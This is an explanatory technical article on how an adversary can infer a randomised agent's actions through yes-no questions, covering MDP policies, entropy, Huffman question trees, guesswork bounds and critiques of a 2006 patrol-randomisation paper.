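# Defending agents against policy inference from yes-no queries

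## What does it mean to infer an agent's policy by asking yes-no questions?

Policy inference is the attempt to work out, from the outside, how an agent chooses its actions. The agent may be a robot, a piece of software or a guard with a schedule. The security literature calls the person making the inference the adversary. For example, a smuggler wants to know which way a patrol will turn, and a seller wants to know how high a buyer's software will bid. In a simple version of the problem, the adversary can only ask yes-no questions, such as "is it heading north?". The agent can defend itself by choosing partly at random, so that the adversary has to ask more questions, but this usually lowers the agent's performance because random choices are mostly worse.

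Paruchuri, Tambe and colleagues posed the problem in this form in *Security in Multiagent Systems by Policy Randomization* (2006). They considered unmanned aircraft patrolling a region while an unseen observer watches them, and they measured unpredictability using information theory.

### The agent and its policy

Planning researchers usually describe such an agent with a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of states (the situations the agent can be in), actions, transition probabilities and rewards. The transition probabilities give the chance of reaching each next state when the agent takes a given action in a given state. The reward is a number that measures how good that action is in that state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent aims to collect as much reward as it can, on average, over its whole run.

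A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. It is deterministic if it assigns a single action to each state, and randomised if it gives more than one action a positive probability in at least one state.

Suppose a patrol drone can fly in one of four directions. Flying north is worth 10, because most of what it has to watch is there, while east is worth 8, south 6 and west 4. The drone earns 10 each time if it always flies north, and (10 + 8 + 6 + 4) / 4 = 7 on average if it picks each direction with equal probability.

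Entropy measures how unpredictable each of these drones is. An outcome of probability p contributes p × log2(1/p), and the sum over all outcomes is the entropy in bits. For the drone that always flies north, the only term is 1 × log2(1), which is 0 bits. For the drone that picks uniformly, there are four terms of ¼ × log2(4), or half a bit each, so the total is 2 bits, the maximum for four actions. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, so the uniform drone is as hard to predict as two tosses. In an MDP with many states, each state has its own entropy, so a drone can be quite random over the city and entirely predictable on its way home.

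The uniform drone has therefore given up 3 points of reward for 2 bits. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on what somebody could do to a drone they can predict, which the four reward numbers don't measure.

The lost reward can itself help an attacker. In *Time-Constrained Intelligent Adversaries for Automation Vulnerability Testing*, Ward, Bott and colleagues (2025) simulated several kinds of attacker against teams of patrol robots. An attack succeeded if no robot visited the chosen spot for a set time. An attacker that learned by watching succeeded in 74% of attempts against robots that moved at random between neighbouring locations, compared with 64% to 71% against three patrols designed to cover the ground efficiently. The random robots left large areas unvisited for long stretches, which the attacker could exploit without predicting their next move.

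### The probe

A probe is one yes-no question that the adversary asks about the agent's action. Suppose a drone has picked its heading and the adversary is trying to find out which one. "Is it heading north?" is a single-action question, and "Is it heading north or east?" is a set question.

An adversary can probe an agent without putting a question into words or asking the agent anything. A lookout under the northern route who sees whether the drone passes overhead has the answer to a single-action question. The model is a good deal more idealised than this, because its answers are always true and the heading stays fixed while the adversary is still asking.

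An adversary who knows that a drone always flies north needs no questions to determine its heading. If the adversary instead knows that the drone chooses uniformly among four headings, it can find the heading with two set questions, which ask whether the heading belongs to a given set. The first narrows the four headings to two, and the second identifies the right one. If the adversary can only ask about one heading at a time, the number of questions it needs depends on luck. The number of questions therefore depends on both the policy's probabilities and the kind of question allowed, and exact formulas can describe this relationship.

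### Action, policy and goal

"Working out what the agent is up to" can mean finding its current action, the policy that produced that action, or the goal or private limit behind the policy. These are easy to confuse, and a defence that protects one may not protect the others.

In the 2006 model, the adversary tries to identify the agent's exact action in its current state. This knowledge soon goes out of date. Learning that the agent is heading north, for example, is useful for only one flight.

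The policy is the set of probabilities with which the drone chooses its actions, and knowing it is useful until the operator changes it. One flight north shows only that the drone sometimes flies north, so the adversary has to ask about many flights to distinguish a drone that always flies north from one that does so half the time. Even an adversary who knows that the policy is uniform cannot predict where the drone is heading today. But if the policy is deterministic and the adversary knows this, a single observed heading reveals the policy in that state and every later action there.

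The learning attacker in the simulations by Ward and colleagues tried to infer something close to the policy. It started each scenario with an untrained neural network, watched the robots' positions, and learned to predict which places would stay unvisited for long enough to attack. It succeeded 60% of the time when it had five minutes to watch and strike, and 76% when it had an hour. An attacker who struck at a random time and place succeeded about 53% of the time in either case. The network doesn't recover the patrol's probabilities themselves, but it learns as much about them as an intruder can use, which is probably enough for most real adversaries.

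The drone's goal is its list of rewards, 10, 8, 6 and 4. Anyone who has this list and knows that the drone simply maximises its reward can derive its policy and heading without asking any questions. Its behaviour reveals less about its goal. Someone who sees the drone always fly north can infer that north has the highest reward, but not whether east is worth 8 or 9.9.

When software bargains for its owner, the other side wants to learn the owner's private limit. Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, gives the example of an agent buying health insurance with a secret budget of $3,000. It offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950, and the shrinking increases suggest a ceiling near $3,000. Encrypting the budget does not help, because the other side can infer it from the offers.

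Rani then simulated 3,000 negotiations and trained three kinds of statistical model to guess the budget from the offers and their timing. When the agent followed a fixed concession rule, the models came within a narrow tolerance of the true budget in 82% to 83% of cases. When the agent added random noise to its offers, this fell to between 33% and 40%. Always guessing the average would have come within the same tolerance in about 10% of cases, so the agent still revealed some information about its budget despite the noise.

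These numbers call for some caution. The models were trained on negotiations without noise and tested on negotiations with it, which makes the defence look stronger, although a version that adapted to the noise did only 1.6 percentage points better. The agent also never offered more than its true budget, so its highest offer was still a clue to that budget, as Rani acknowledges. The adversary only observed the negotiations. Rani leaves open the case of a counterparty who makes offers designed to test the agent's limit, which would be closer to asking yes-no questions.

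### What the adversary knows before it asks

The number of questions an adversary needs depends on what it already knows. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attackers on machine-learning systems by their knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing and may have only query access, the ability to submit inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box attackers fall in between. In the drone example, a white-box adversary knows the four probabilities but not today's draw, while a black-box adversary must also estimate the probabilities from the answers.

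White-box attacks assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the system. NIST calls such assumptions very strong, but they allow a system to be tested against the worst case. Claude Shannon made this argument for ciphers in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). He assumed that the enemy knows the system in use and all its probabilities, and lacks only the particular key. He called this assumption "pessimistic and hence safe", and in the long run realistic, because the designer has to expect the enemy to find out the system eventually.

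The comparison with ciphers carries over rather well, with the policy corresponding to the cipher system and the random draw to the key. Shannon points out that a system with only one key has no secrecy, because the enemy then has the same information as the intended reader. A deterministic policy is like a one-key system because it has no random draw to hide from an adversary who knows the rule.

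Still, the pessimism can lower average performance. *The Impact of Adversarial Knowledge on Adversarial Planning in Perimeter Patrol* (Agmon, Sadov and colleagues, 2008) models robots that circle a fence and at each step either carry on or turn round. In one example, there are twelve sections of fence to protect and an intruder needs eleven time steps to get through. Robots that never turn are certain to catch an intruder in eleven of the sections and certain to miss one in the twelfth, so their average chance of detection is about 92%. If they instead turn at random, with the probability chosen to protect the weakest section, the chance of detection there rises from 0 to 43%, but the average falls to 57.5%.

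An intruder who knows the patrol goes straight to the unguarded section, so the randomised patrol is plainly better against them. An intruder who knows nothing and picks a section blindly is more likely to meet a robot on the deterministic patrol, and Agmon and colleagues proved that never turning is the robots' best strategy against such an intruder. They also had 68 people play the intruder in a computer game. The deterministic patrol did best against players with no information about the robots, and the randomised one did best against players who had watched for a long time. A compromise between the two worked best against players who had watched only briefly.

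So assuming that the adversary knows the policy is a decision about which error to guard against. If a patrol flies the same district every day in plain view, it is hard to see how the operator could count on the adversary's ignorance, and the perimeter study describes a wholly ignorant intruder as unrealistic in many cases. Wrongly assuming ignorance can also make the patrol useless. *Multi-Robot Adversarial Patrolling* (Agmon, Kaminka and Kraus, 2011) notes that an intruder who knows a deterministic patrol can often get through undetected, and in some cases is guaranteed to.

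### The 2006 threat model

Paruchuri and colleagues assume that the agent knows almost nothing about its adversary. In their example, drones watch over a region in a humanitarian crisis. An adversary may want to disrupt food convoys, harm refugees or shoot down the drones, but the planner doesn't know all the adversary's options or how much the adversary would value each. The planner therefore can't compute the adversary's best attack and prepare for it, but can make the drones hard to predict whatever the adversary intends.

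To be on the safe side the model grants the adversary two things:

- **The agent's state.** Where everyone can see the whole situation this is trivial. Where the agent itself has only partial information, the adversary can estimate what the agent believes, for instance by eavesdropping on its sensors or by standing nearby with similar ones.
- **The agent's policy.** The adversary may have learned it from repeated observation or got hold of it by espionage.

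The adversary knows everything except the outcome of the random draw, which it finds by probing. The agent picks a randomised policy that is as unpredictable as possible while still earning at least a set amount of reward, the reward floor. Earlier planning work also produced randomised policies, but as a by-product of, for example, limits on resources.

The paper adds that a weaker adversary will in general only make the agent more secure. That seems right for a policy already chosen, because knowing less should not make guessing easier. But a policy chosen with a strong adversary in mind may not be the best one against a weak adversary, as the perimeter results show.

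*Coordinating Randomized Policies for Increasing Security of Agent Systems*, a later paper by much of the same group (Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues), keeps this approach when the planner has no model of the adversary. When the planner knows something about the adversary's options and payoffs, the paper uses game theory instead. The system that has scheduled checkpoints at Los Angeles airport since August 2007 uses the game-theoretic approach, so its adoption is not evidence for maximising entropy.

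The 2006 adversary is so dangerous to an ordinary agent because standard planning methods tend to produce deterministic policies. With one state, a randomised drone's expected reward is a weighted average of 10, 8, 6 and 4, so the drone maximises it by always heading north, which earns 10.

When there are many states, an action also affects which state the agent reaches next, so its value is the immediate reward plus the expected future reward. The value of randomising in a state is still a weighted average of the action values, so always choosing the best action does at least as well.

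Paruchuri and colleagues reach the same result with a linear program. Let x(s, a) be the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s. The total reward is the sum of r(s, a) × x(s, a), where r(s, a) is the reward, and the constraints require the agent to leave each state as often as it arrives or starts there. The policy's probability of taking a in s is x(s, a) divided by the sum of x over all actions in s. A linear objective has a maximum at a corner of the region the constraints allow, and at a corner only one action in each visited state has a positive x.

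This shows that at least one optimal policy is deterministic, but others may not be. If north and east were both worth 10, the drone could choose between them by tossing a coin, which would give 1 bit of entropy with no loss of reward. Such exact ties are rare when rewards come from measurement or, as in the 2006 experiments, from a random number generator. In those experiments, the policy was deterministic when the planners allowed no loss of reward. The result also assumes that the agent can observe its state fully and has no further constraints to meet. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning Using NMPC and Policy Gradients* (2019) accordingly states that any fully observable MDP has a deterministic policy among its solutions.

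An ordinary MDP does not model an adversary, so its objective does not penalize predictability. The planner returns the policy that always flies the drone north, and an adversary who knows the drone's state and policy can predict its heading before it takes off.

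## How many questions does it take to identify the agent's action?

Suppose again that the adversary knows the drone's policy but not the heading it drew today, that the heading stays fixed during the questioning, and that every answer is true. We can then calculate exactly how many questions the adversary needs.

### Set questions

Every plan for asking yes-no questions forms a tree. The adversary starts at the root with its first question, follows one branch on a yes and the other on a no, and stops at a leaf, where only one action is still possible. The depth of that leaf is the number of questions needed to identify the action. The expected number of questions is the sum, over all actions, of each action's probability times its depth.

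If the adversary can ask about any set of actions, David Huffman's procedure builds the best tree of questions. Huffman found it in 1951 as a graduate student at MIT, while looking for the shortest binary codes for a term paper that would excuse him from the final exam. He didn't know that his professor had been working on the same problem, as Moffat recounts in *Huffman Coding*. The procedure applies to questions as well as codes because, if 1 stands for yes and 0 for no, the answers that lead to an action spell out its codeword.

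The procedure works from the leaves upwards. Suppose the drone flies north with probability 0.3, east 0.3, south 0.2 and west 0.2.

1. Join the two least likely actions, south and west, into a group with probability 0.4.
2. The list is now north 0.3, east 0.3 and the south-west group 0.4. Join the two smallest entries, north and east, into a group with probability 0.6.
3. Join the two groups. Their probability is 1, so the tree is complete.

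The adversary then starts at the top of the tree and asks "Is it north or east?" If the answer is yes, it asks "Is it north?", and if the answer is no, it asks "Is it south?" This always takes two questions, and the entropy of the policy is 1.97 bits.

Joining the two least likely actions works because they belong at the bottom of the tree. If a tree has a more likely action deeper than a less likely one, swapping them lowers the average number of questions. So there is always a best tree in which the two least likely actions sit side by side at the greatest depth, where one last question separates them. Treating that pair as a single action leaves a smaller problem of the same kind, to which the same argument applies.

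The expected number of questions in the best tree lies between the entropy H and H + 1. If a fair coin decided each answer, the probability of reaching an action at depth d would be q = 2^−d. The action's depth is therefore log2(1/q), and the expected number of questions is the sum of p × log2(1/q) over all actions, where p is each action's true probability. Dagan, Filmus and colleagues (2016), in *Twenty (simple) questions*, split this sum into H and the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the sum of p × log2(p/q). The divergence measures how far q is from p and is never negative, so the expected number of questions can't be lower than H.

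The divergence is zero only when p and q agree for every action, so the adversary can average exactly H questions only if every probability is a power of one half, such as 1/2, 1/4 or 1/8. Each question in the best tree then has an even chance of a yes, and its answer provides one full bit.

The upper limit of H + 1 comes from giving each action with probability p a depth of log2(1/p), rounded up. In the example, an action with probability 0.3 gets a depth of 2 (from 1.74), and one with probability 0.2 gets a depth of 3 (from 2.32). Rounding adds less than one question to each action, so the average stays below H + 1. By Kraft's inequality, a binary tree with a given set of depths exists whenever the values of 2^−d add up to no more than 1. These depths meet that condition because each 2^−d is at most p, and the values of p add up to 1. In the example, the rounded tree takes 2.4 questions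 on average, and Huffman's tree, which can't be worse, takes 2.

The excess over the entropy H approaches a whole question only when one action dominates. A drone that flies north 99% of the time and east otherwise has an entropy of 0.08 bits, but an adversary must still ask one question to be certain of its action. *Twenty Questions Games Always End With Yes* (Gill and Wu, 2010) uses Robert Gallager's bound, which limits the excess to at most the largest action probability plus 0.086. If a policy's likeliest action has probability 0.3, the excess is less than 0.39 of a question.

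Huffman's sets can be awkward to ask about in practice. Sixteen actions can be divided into two groups in 32,767 ways, and a lookout has a limited number of places to stand. But if the actions have a natural order, as bids do, Dagan and colleagues proved that the adversary can keep the average number of questions at or below H + 1 by asking only "is it less than c?" and "is it exactly c?", where c is any action. Their method asks about the most likely remaining action if its probability is above 0.3, and otherwise asks the "less than" question that divides the remaining probability most evenly.

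The "exactly" questions are necessary. Suppose a buyer's software bids $50 in 98% of cases, and $40 or $60 in 1% each. Asking "Is it $50?" usually identifies the bid immediately, so the adversary needs 1.02 questions on average. With only "less than" questions, it has to rule out both $40 and $60 to identify a $50 bid, which raises the average to 1.99 questions. Entropy is therefore a fair guide to what an adversary can do with ordinary questions, provided it can ask about more than one action at a time.

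### Single-action questions

An adversary who can ask about only one action at a time can choose only the order of its questions. Asking about actions from most to least likely minimises the average number of questions, because swapping any pair that is out of order lowers the average. Saito and Joudeh (2025), in *Soft Guessing Under Logarithmic Loss Allowing Errors and Variable-Length Source Coding*, credit Erdal Arıkan with a stronger result: the same order minimises the average of every positive power of the number of questions, such as its square or cube. This order therefore also suits an adversary who particularly wants to avoid a long search.

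Number the actions so that p1 is the largest probability and pn the smallest. The expected number of questions is then

1·p1 + 2·p2 + ... + (n−1)·p(n−1) + (n−1)·pn.

The last two terms have the same multiplier because only one action is left after n−1 "no" answers, so identifying it takes no further question. Paruchuri and colleagues use this formula to count an adversary's probes in one state.

Information theorists call the expected number of single-action questions in this order *guesswork*. They usually count questions until the answer is yes, even when only one action remains, which adds pn to the total. The figures here leave out the question about that last action unless otherwise noted.

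For four equally likely headings, the formula gives (1 + 2 + 3 + 3) / 4 = 2.25 questions. For the drone with probabilities 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, it gives 2.1. Both cases take 2 set questions.

Entropy is still a lower bound when the adversary can only ask about one action at a time. "Is it north?" is a set question about a set with one member, so the coin argument covers this case too. *The entropy of lies* (Dagan, Filmus and colleagues, 2018) states the bound for any binary tree. Limiting the adversary to fewer kinds of question cannot lower the number of questions it needs, but can raise it a lot. *Guessing and Entropy* (Massey, 1994) showed that entropy puts no useful upper limit on guesswork.

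Limiting the adversary to questions about single actions doesn't always increase the average number of questions it needs. If the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, it needs 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.375 + 0.375 = 1.75 single-action questions on average. This equals the entropy, so questions about sets of actions can't do better. In general, when actions are ranked from most to least likely, asking about them one at a time takes as few questions on average as Huffman's tree if each action is at least as likely as all the actions two or more places below it combined.

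An example from Moffat also meets this condition, though its probabilities aren't powers of one half. A patrol takes six routes on 10, 6, 2, 1, 1 and 1 days out of every 21. Depending on how ties are broken, Huffman's procedure gives depths of 1, 2, 4, 4, 4 and 4 or 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 5. The second plan asks about the routes in order. Both plans use 42 questions over the 21 days, or 2 a day on average, and the entropy is 1.98 bits. A patrol with such strong favourites gains nothing when the adversary can watch only one route at a time.

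When all n actions are equally likely, the formula simplifies to n/2 + 1/2 − 1/n, which grows in proportion to n. The number of set questions grows only with the logarithm of n.

| Equally likely actions | Set questions | Single-action questions (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 16 | 4 | 8.44 |
| 64 | 6 | 32.48 |
| 256 | 8 | 128.50 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 512.50 |

Doubling the number of actions adds one set question, but in the lower rows it roughly doubles the number of single-action questions. The value of extra routes to an operator therefore depends on what the adversary can observe. Suppose sixteen equally likely routes leave the base through two valleys, eight through each. A lookout at the mouth of one valley learns whether the agent took one of those eight routes, which answers a set question. If the adversary starts there and then checks routes one at a time,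 it needs 1 + 4.38 = 5.38 questions on average instead of 8.44, a reduction of more than a third.

The adversary may also get a clue without asking, for instance by hearing which way the engines fade. It should then update the probabilities and ask about the actions from most to least likely. *Tail exponents of conditional guesswork via the method of types* (2026) gives this as the optimal strategy for a guesser with side information. The agent's state is also such a clue, so the adversary uses the probabilities for the drone's current state rather than its average behaviour over the whole flight.

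All these counts assume that the adversary keeps track of the noes. Scouts who can't communicate may check the same route twice. *A Unified Framework for Problems on Guessing, Source Coding and Task Partitioning* (Kumar, Sunny and colleagues, 2019) describes a guesser with no memory, who draws each guess independently at random. To minimise the expected number of guesses, this guesser should pick each action with a probability proportional to the square root of p. The expected number of guesses, up to and including the yes, is then the square of the sum of those square roots. For four equally likely actions that is 4, compared with 2.5 for a guesser who remembers. For sixteen it is 16 compared with 8.5, or nearly double. An operator can hardly count on the scouts being so poorly coordinated.

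### When the adversary has only k questions

An adversary may have time for only a few questions before a drone changes its heading. Kurri, Kosut and Sankar (2021), in *Evaluating Multiple Guesses by an Adversary via a Tunable Loss Function*, give the example of a login page that allows several password attempts before locking the user out. If the adversary can ask k questions, each about a single action, it should ask about the k most likely actions. Its chance of hearing a yes is then the sum of the k largest probabilities, p1 + ... + pk.

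If a drone chooses among four equally likely headings, an observer who asks about one heading at a time has a 25% chance of identifying the right one with one question and a 50% chance with two. If the headings have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and the observer asks about the most likely ones first, the chances are 50% and 75%. The chance with one question is p1, the probability of the most likely heading. The min-entropy, log2(1/p1), expresses this chance in bits, and is 2 bits for the first drone and 1 bit for the second.

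An adversary that has to act when its questions run out can do somewhat better than these figures by guessing. If it asks about single actions and every answer is no, it can guess the most likely action it hasn't asked about, which raises its chance of being right to the sum of the k + 1 largest probabilities. Set questions raise that chance further. The answers to k set questions sort the actions into up to 2^k groups, so the adversary can put the 2^k most likely actions into different groups and guess the most likely action in the group that matches the answers. With three questions and sixteen equally likely routes, it is right 25% of the time if it asks about single actions and 50% if it asks about sets. A fourth question raises these figures to 31% and 100%.

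The expected number of questions can make a weak policy look respectable, while the success rate within k questions can show its weakness. Suppose a drone flies north with probability 0.97 and in each other direction with probability 0.01. An adversary who insists on certainty needs 0.97 + 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.03 = 1.05 single-action questions on average, nearly half of the 2.25 needed for the uniform drone. But an adversary who asks nothing and bets on north is right 97% of the time. Asking questions adds only the last 3 percentage points of confidence, and a smuggler would probably do without them. The chance of success within a few questions therefore seems more useful to an operator whose adversary will act on a good guess.

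### Two loose ends in the 2006 paper

Paruchuri and colleagues define a probe as a question about one particular action, with the probing stopping at the first yes. Their formula fits this definition, since it counts questions about single actions, asked in order from most to least probable. They also write that the adversary "uses the Huffman procedure" to keep the number of probes as low as possible, but that procedure would often require questions about sets of actions, so the mention of Huffman is probably a mistake.

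How much this matters depends on the number of actions. With four, single-action questions take on average at most a quarter of a question more than Huffman's tree, and the gap is that large only when the actions are equally likely. With sixteen equally likely actions, the formula gives 8.44 questions and Huffman's procedure gives 4, so a reader who mistook the formula for the Huffman count would think the policy had about twice as much protection against set questions as it does.

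The paper is also inconsistent about deterministic policies. According to its text, the adversary runs no probes against such a policy because it already knows the action, but the formula gives one probe. For example, if a drone has four possible headings and always flies north, then p1 is 1 and the other probabilities are 0, so the formula comes to 1 × 1 = 1.

This happens because the formula counts actions the drone never takes. Moffat avoids the same problem in coding by removing symbols with zero weight before building the code. If the adversary likewise removes headings with zero probability, one action is left, so n is 1 and the formula gives (1 − 1) × 1 = 0. The correction also applies to partly randomised policies. If a drone flies north or east with equal probability and never south or west, the adversary needs one question to identify its heading, but the formula gives 1.5 when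 applied to all four headings.

The extra probe can add up over a flight. Paruchuri and colleagues total the probes for the whole MDP by summing the counts for each state, weighted by how often the agent visits it. They set the weight to zero for states that don't interest the adversary. Suppose a drone makes three choices over the city, each among four equally likely headings, and then always takes the same route home. The total should be 3 × 2.25 = 6.75 probes, but the uncorrected formula adds one for the flight home and gives 7.75. A later paper by Paruchuri and colleagues repeats the results on entropy and reward but leaves out the probe count, so it doesn't settle either point.

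One could defend the answer of 1 for a deterministic policy by requiring the adversary to hear a yes before it stops. Gill and Wu study this rule, which applies in Twenty Questions, where the player has to name the object. It would suit a saboteur who must see the drone overhead before firing. But under this rule the last action also needs a question, so the final term of the formula should be n·pn, and four equally likely headings take 2.5 questions instead of 2.25.

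The rule also changes which plan is best. For four actions, Gill and Wu show that asking about them one at a time is never worse than starting with a question that divides them into pairs. With probabilities of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, asking one at a time takes 2.3 questions on average and starting with pairs takes 2.4, although Huffman's procedure produces the tree with pairs. Set questions regain their advantage when there are more actions. With sixteen equally likely actions, halving takes 4.5 questions on average, including the final yes, while asking one at a time takes 8.5.

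## Does a higher-entropy policy always cost the adversary more questions?

Paruchuri and colleagues chose entropy as their measure of unpredictability because the average number of yes-no questions can't be lower than the entropy. By raising this lower bound, they write, "we can be sure to increase the average number of probes". That doesn't quite follow, because the average may already be well above the bound and could then fall while the bound rises. In their experiment, entropy and the average number of questions rose together, but the way they built the policies made this very likely.

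### The 2006 probe experiment

Paruchuri and colleagues generated ten MDPs, each representing the flight of one drone over 28 to 40 regions. From any region the drone could move to one of four others, with random transition probabilities and rewards. For each MDP they computed policies with several reward floors, since a lower floor leaves more room for randomness. They then used their formula for single-action questions to calculate how many probes an adversary would need, rather than measuring the number by probing a drone.

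The number of probes rose with entropy for all three adversaries considered. One watched every state, another watched only some states, and the third had a noisy copy of the policy, in which two actions in each state had the wrong probabilities. Each point on the third adversary's graph is an average over 50 noisy copies. At an entropy of 8, the adversary that watched every state needed about 9 probes.

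Both figures are sums over all the states the drone visits. A single choice would need at least 256 possible actions to have 8 bits of entropy. If the drone chooses among four moves in each region, one choice has at most 2 bits, so four such choices have at most 8. A uniform choice among four actions takes 2.25 probes for its 2 bits, or 1.125 probes per bit, the same ratio as 9 to 8. This match is closer than expected, because the highest possible entropy averaged 8.89 bits, so the policies at 8 bits can't all have been uniform. Still, it suggests that the result mostly describes nearly uniform choices among four actions, where entropy and the number of probes are bound to be close.

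The adversary needs more questions when the noisy copy puts the headings in the wrong order. If the headings have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and the copy swaps the first two, the adversary needs 2 questions on average instead of 1.75. A wrong order can never help, so this part of the result was inevitable. The penalty shrank as entropy rose and vanished at the maximum, where every order is equally good. An operator who already randomises uniformly therefore gains nothing from an adversary's mistakes about the policy.

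The two-drone version used ten variants of a problem in which the drones protect food convoys from a landmine on the left or right of the route. Each drone can shoot left, shoot right or use its sensors, and the two can't communicate. Paruchuri and colleagues added the two drones' entropies together with equal weight, and did the same with the number of probes. Again the adversary needed more probes as entropy rose. The drones never reached their maximum combined entropy, because two drones that randomise separately sometimes shoot in different directions, which damages the route and leaves the mine in place.

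### When more randomness does mean more questions

For the single drones, the planning method maximised reward while giving every action at least a minimum probability in each state. Unless actions tie for best, the optimal policy gives each action the minimum and adds all the remaining probability to the best one. With four actions and a minimum of 0.08, for example, the probabilities are 0.76, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.08. Raising the minimum moves probability from the best action equally to the other three.

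A change of this kind can't make the adversary's work in that state easier. Let S_k be the sum of the k largest probabilities, which is the adversary's chance of a yes within k guesses. The adversary makes guess k + 1 only if the first k have failed, which happens with probability 1 − S_k. The average number of guesses up to the yes is therefore

1 + (1 − S_1) + (1 − S_2) + ...

If a new policy lowers some of these sums and raises none, the adversary needs more guesses on average, the entropy rises, and the number of set questions can't fall. Moving probability from a more likely action to a less likely one always has this effect, provided the less likely action doesn't overtake the other.

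Higher entropy does not guarantee more questions when one policy has the lower sum for some values of k and the higher sum for others. Suppose drone A has the probabilities just given, 0.76 for north and 0.08 for each other heading. Drone B flies north or east with probability 0.49 each, and south or west with probability 0.01 each. A has the higher entropy, 1.18 bits against 1.14, but the adversary needs an average of 1.40 questions to identify A's heading and 1.53 to identify B's, whether it asks about single headings or about sets. With one guess, it is right 76% of the time against A and 49% of the time against B. With two or three guesses, it does better against B. After two, its success rate is 98% against B and 84% against A.

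The gap of 0.13 questions is small because entropy and guesswork can't diverge much with only four headings. With more actions they can diverge enormously, but only in one direction.

### A floor under the number of guesses

High entropy guarantees many single-action questions. Massey proved that if a policy's entropy H is at least 2 bits, the adversary needs an average of at least 2^H/4 + 1 of them. This count and later ones include the question that gets the final yes.

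The proof asks how much entropy is possible if the adversary needs A guesses on average. Consider a comparison distribution in which each guess succeeds with probability 1/A if the earlier ones have failed. The i-th guess is then the right one with probability q_i = (1/A)(1 − 1/A)^(i−1). This is the geometric distribution, and its average is also A. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the policy and this distribution can't be negative, so H is at most the sum of p_i × log2(1/q_i). Each step from i to i + 1 adds the same amount to log2(1/q_i), so its average depends only on A. Working it out gives

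H ≤ log2(A − 1) + A × log2(A/(A − 1)).

The right-hand side grows with A and equals 2 when A is 2, so a policy with at least 2 bits of entropy needs at least 2 guesses. The last term shrinks as A grows and is also 2 when A is 2, so for these policies it is at most 2, and H ≤ log2(A − 1) + 2. Solving for A gives Massey's bound.

Massey's bound can fail below 2 bits. For example, a deterministic policy takes one guess, but the formula gives 1.25. *Variations on a Theme by Massey* (Rioul, 2021) gives a bound that holds at every entropy, 2^H/e + 1/2, where e is about 2.718. This bound is higher than Massey's when the entropy is above about 2.08 bits. *Asymptotically Optimal Massey-Like Inequality on Guessing Entropy* (Tănăsescu, Choudary and colleagues, 2021) shows that no other bound of the form a × b^H + c does better when the entropy is large.

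These lower bounds are much higher than the one Paruchuri and colleagues relied on. For a policy with 10 bits of entropy, their argument guarantees at least 10 questions, while Massey's bound guarantees 257 guesses on average and Rioul's guarantees 377. A uniform choice among 1,024 actions, which also has 10 bits, takes 512.5 guesses on average. Each extra bit roughly doubles Massey's and Rioul's bounds, so adding several bits makes the task harder for an adversary that must try actions one at a time.

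The lower bounds are also easy to compute. Tănăsescu and colleagues use them to judge how much work remains for an attacker who has measured a chip's power consumption while it encrypts. Calculating the exact guesswork for a 16-byte key would mean sorting 2^128 possible keys, whereas the entropies of independent bytes can be added together. The operator of a drone with four headings doesn't need this shortcut and can calculate the guesswork directly.

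### Why there is no useful ceiling

A policy can also take many guesses with very little entropy. Suppose a buyer's software makes its usual bid with probability 0.9 and otherwise picks one of 100 other bids at random, so that each has probability 0.001. Its entropy is

0.9 × log2(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log2(1,000) = 0.137 + 0.997 = 1.13 bits.

The adversary tries the usual bid first. If that fails, the right bid is on average at position 51.5 in the adversary's list, so the average number of guesses is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 51.5 = 6.05. A policy with four equally likely bids has 2 bits of entropy but takes only 2.5 guesses on average. The lower-entropy policy therefore takes more than twice as many guesses.

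The unusual bids contribute 5.15 of the 6.05 guesses. An adversary that can ask about sets needs at most seven questions to separate the 100 unusual bids. It needs 1.67 questions on average for this policy and 2 for the four equal bids, so entropy ranks the two policies correctly for that adversary.

Massey showed that the average number of guesses can be arbitrarily large even when the entropy is close to zero. For any average A above 1, suppose there are L actions, where L is larger than 2A − 1. The first has probability 1 − 2(A − 1)/L, and the others share the rest equally. The average number of guesses is exactly A for every L, because the combined probability of the other actions shrinks in proportion as the list gets longer. The entropy falls towards zero as L grows. With a million actions and an average of 100 guesses, the entropy is less than 0.01 bits, and the adversary's first guess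 is right 99.98% of the time.

The construction needs a very long list of actions. With n actions, the adversary never needs more than (n + 1)/2 guesses on average, which is 2.5 for a drone with four headings. Massey's result therefore matters more for bids, passwords and whole routes than for a single turn.

### Rényi entropy

A different kind of entropy tracks guesswork better. The Rényi entropy of order α is

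H_α = log2(p1^α + p2^α + ... + pn^α) / (1 − α).

The order α of a Rényi entropy sets how much weight unlikely actions get. Their weight falls as α rises, until the most likely action dominates. Shannon entropy is the limit as α approaches 1, and min-entropy is the limit as α goes to infinity. When all actions are equally likely, every order gives the same value.

The order that matters for the average number of guesses is 1/2. In that case 2^H_½ is the square of √p1 + √p2 + ... + √pn. The same quantity appeared earlier as the average number of guesses for an adversary with no memory. For an adversary that remembers its guesses, this number is an upper limit, and dividing it by 1 + ln n gives a lower one:

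2^H_½ / (1 + ln n) ≤ average number of guesses ≤ 2^H_½.

Arikan (1996), in *An inequality on guessing and its application to sequential decoding*, proved a more general form of the lower limit that also covers side information and powers of the number of guesses. Saito and Joudeh give both limits in a still more general setting.

Both limits have short proofs in the simple case. For the upper limit, at least i actions, including the one in position i, are at least as likely as that one. Each contributes at least 1 to the sum of √(p_j/p_i) over all actions j, so i is at most that sum. Multiplying by p_i and adding over all i shows that the average number of guesses is at most the square of the sum of the roots √p_i. The lower limit follows from writing √p_i as √(i × p_i) × √(1/i). By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the square of the sum of the roots is at most the average number of guesses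 times 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n, and that last sum is at most 1 + ln n.

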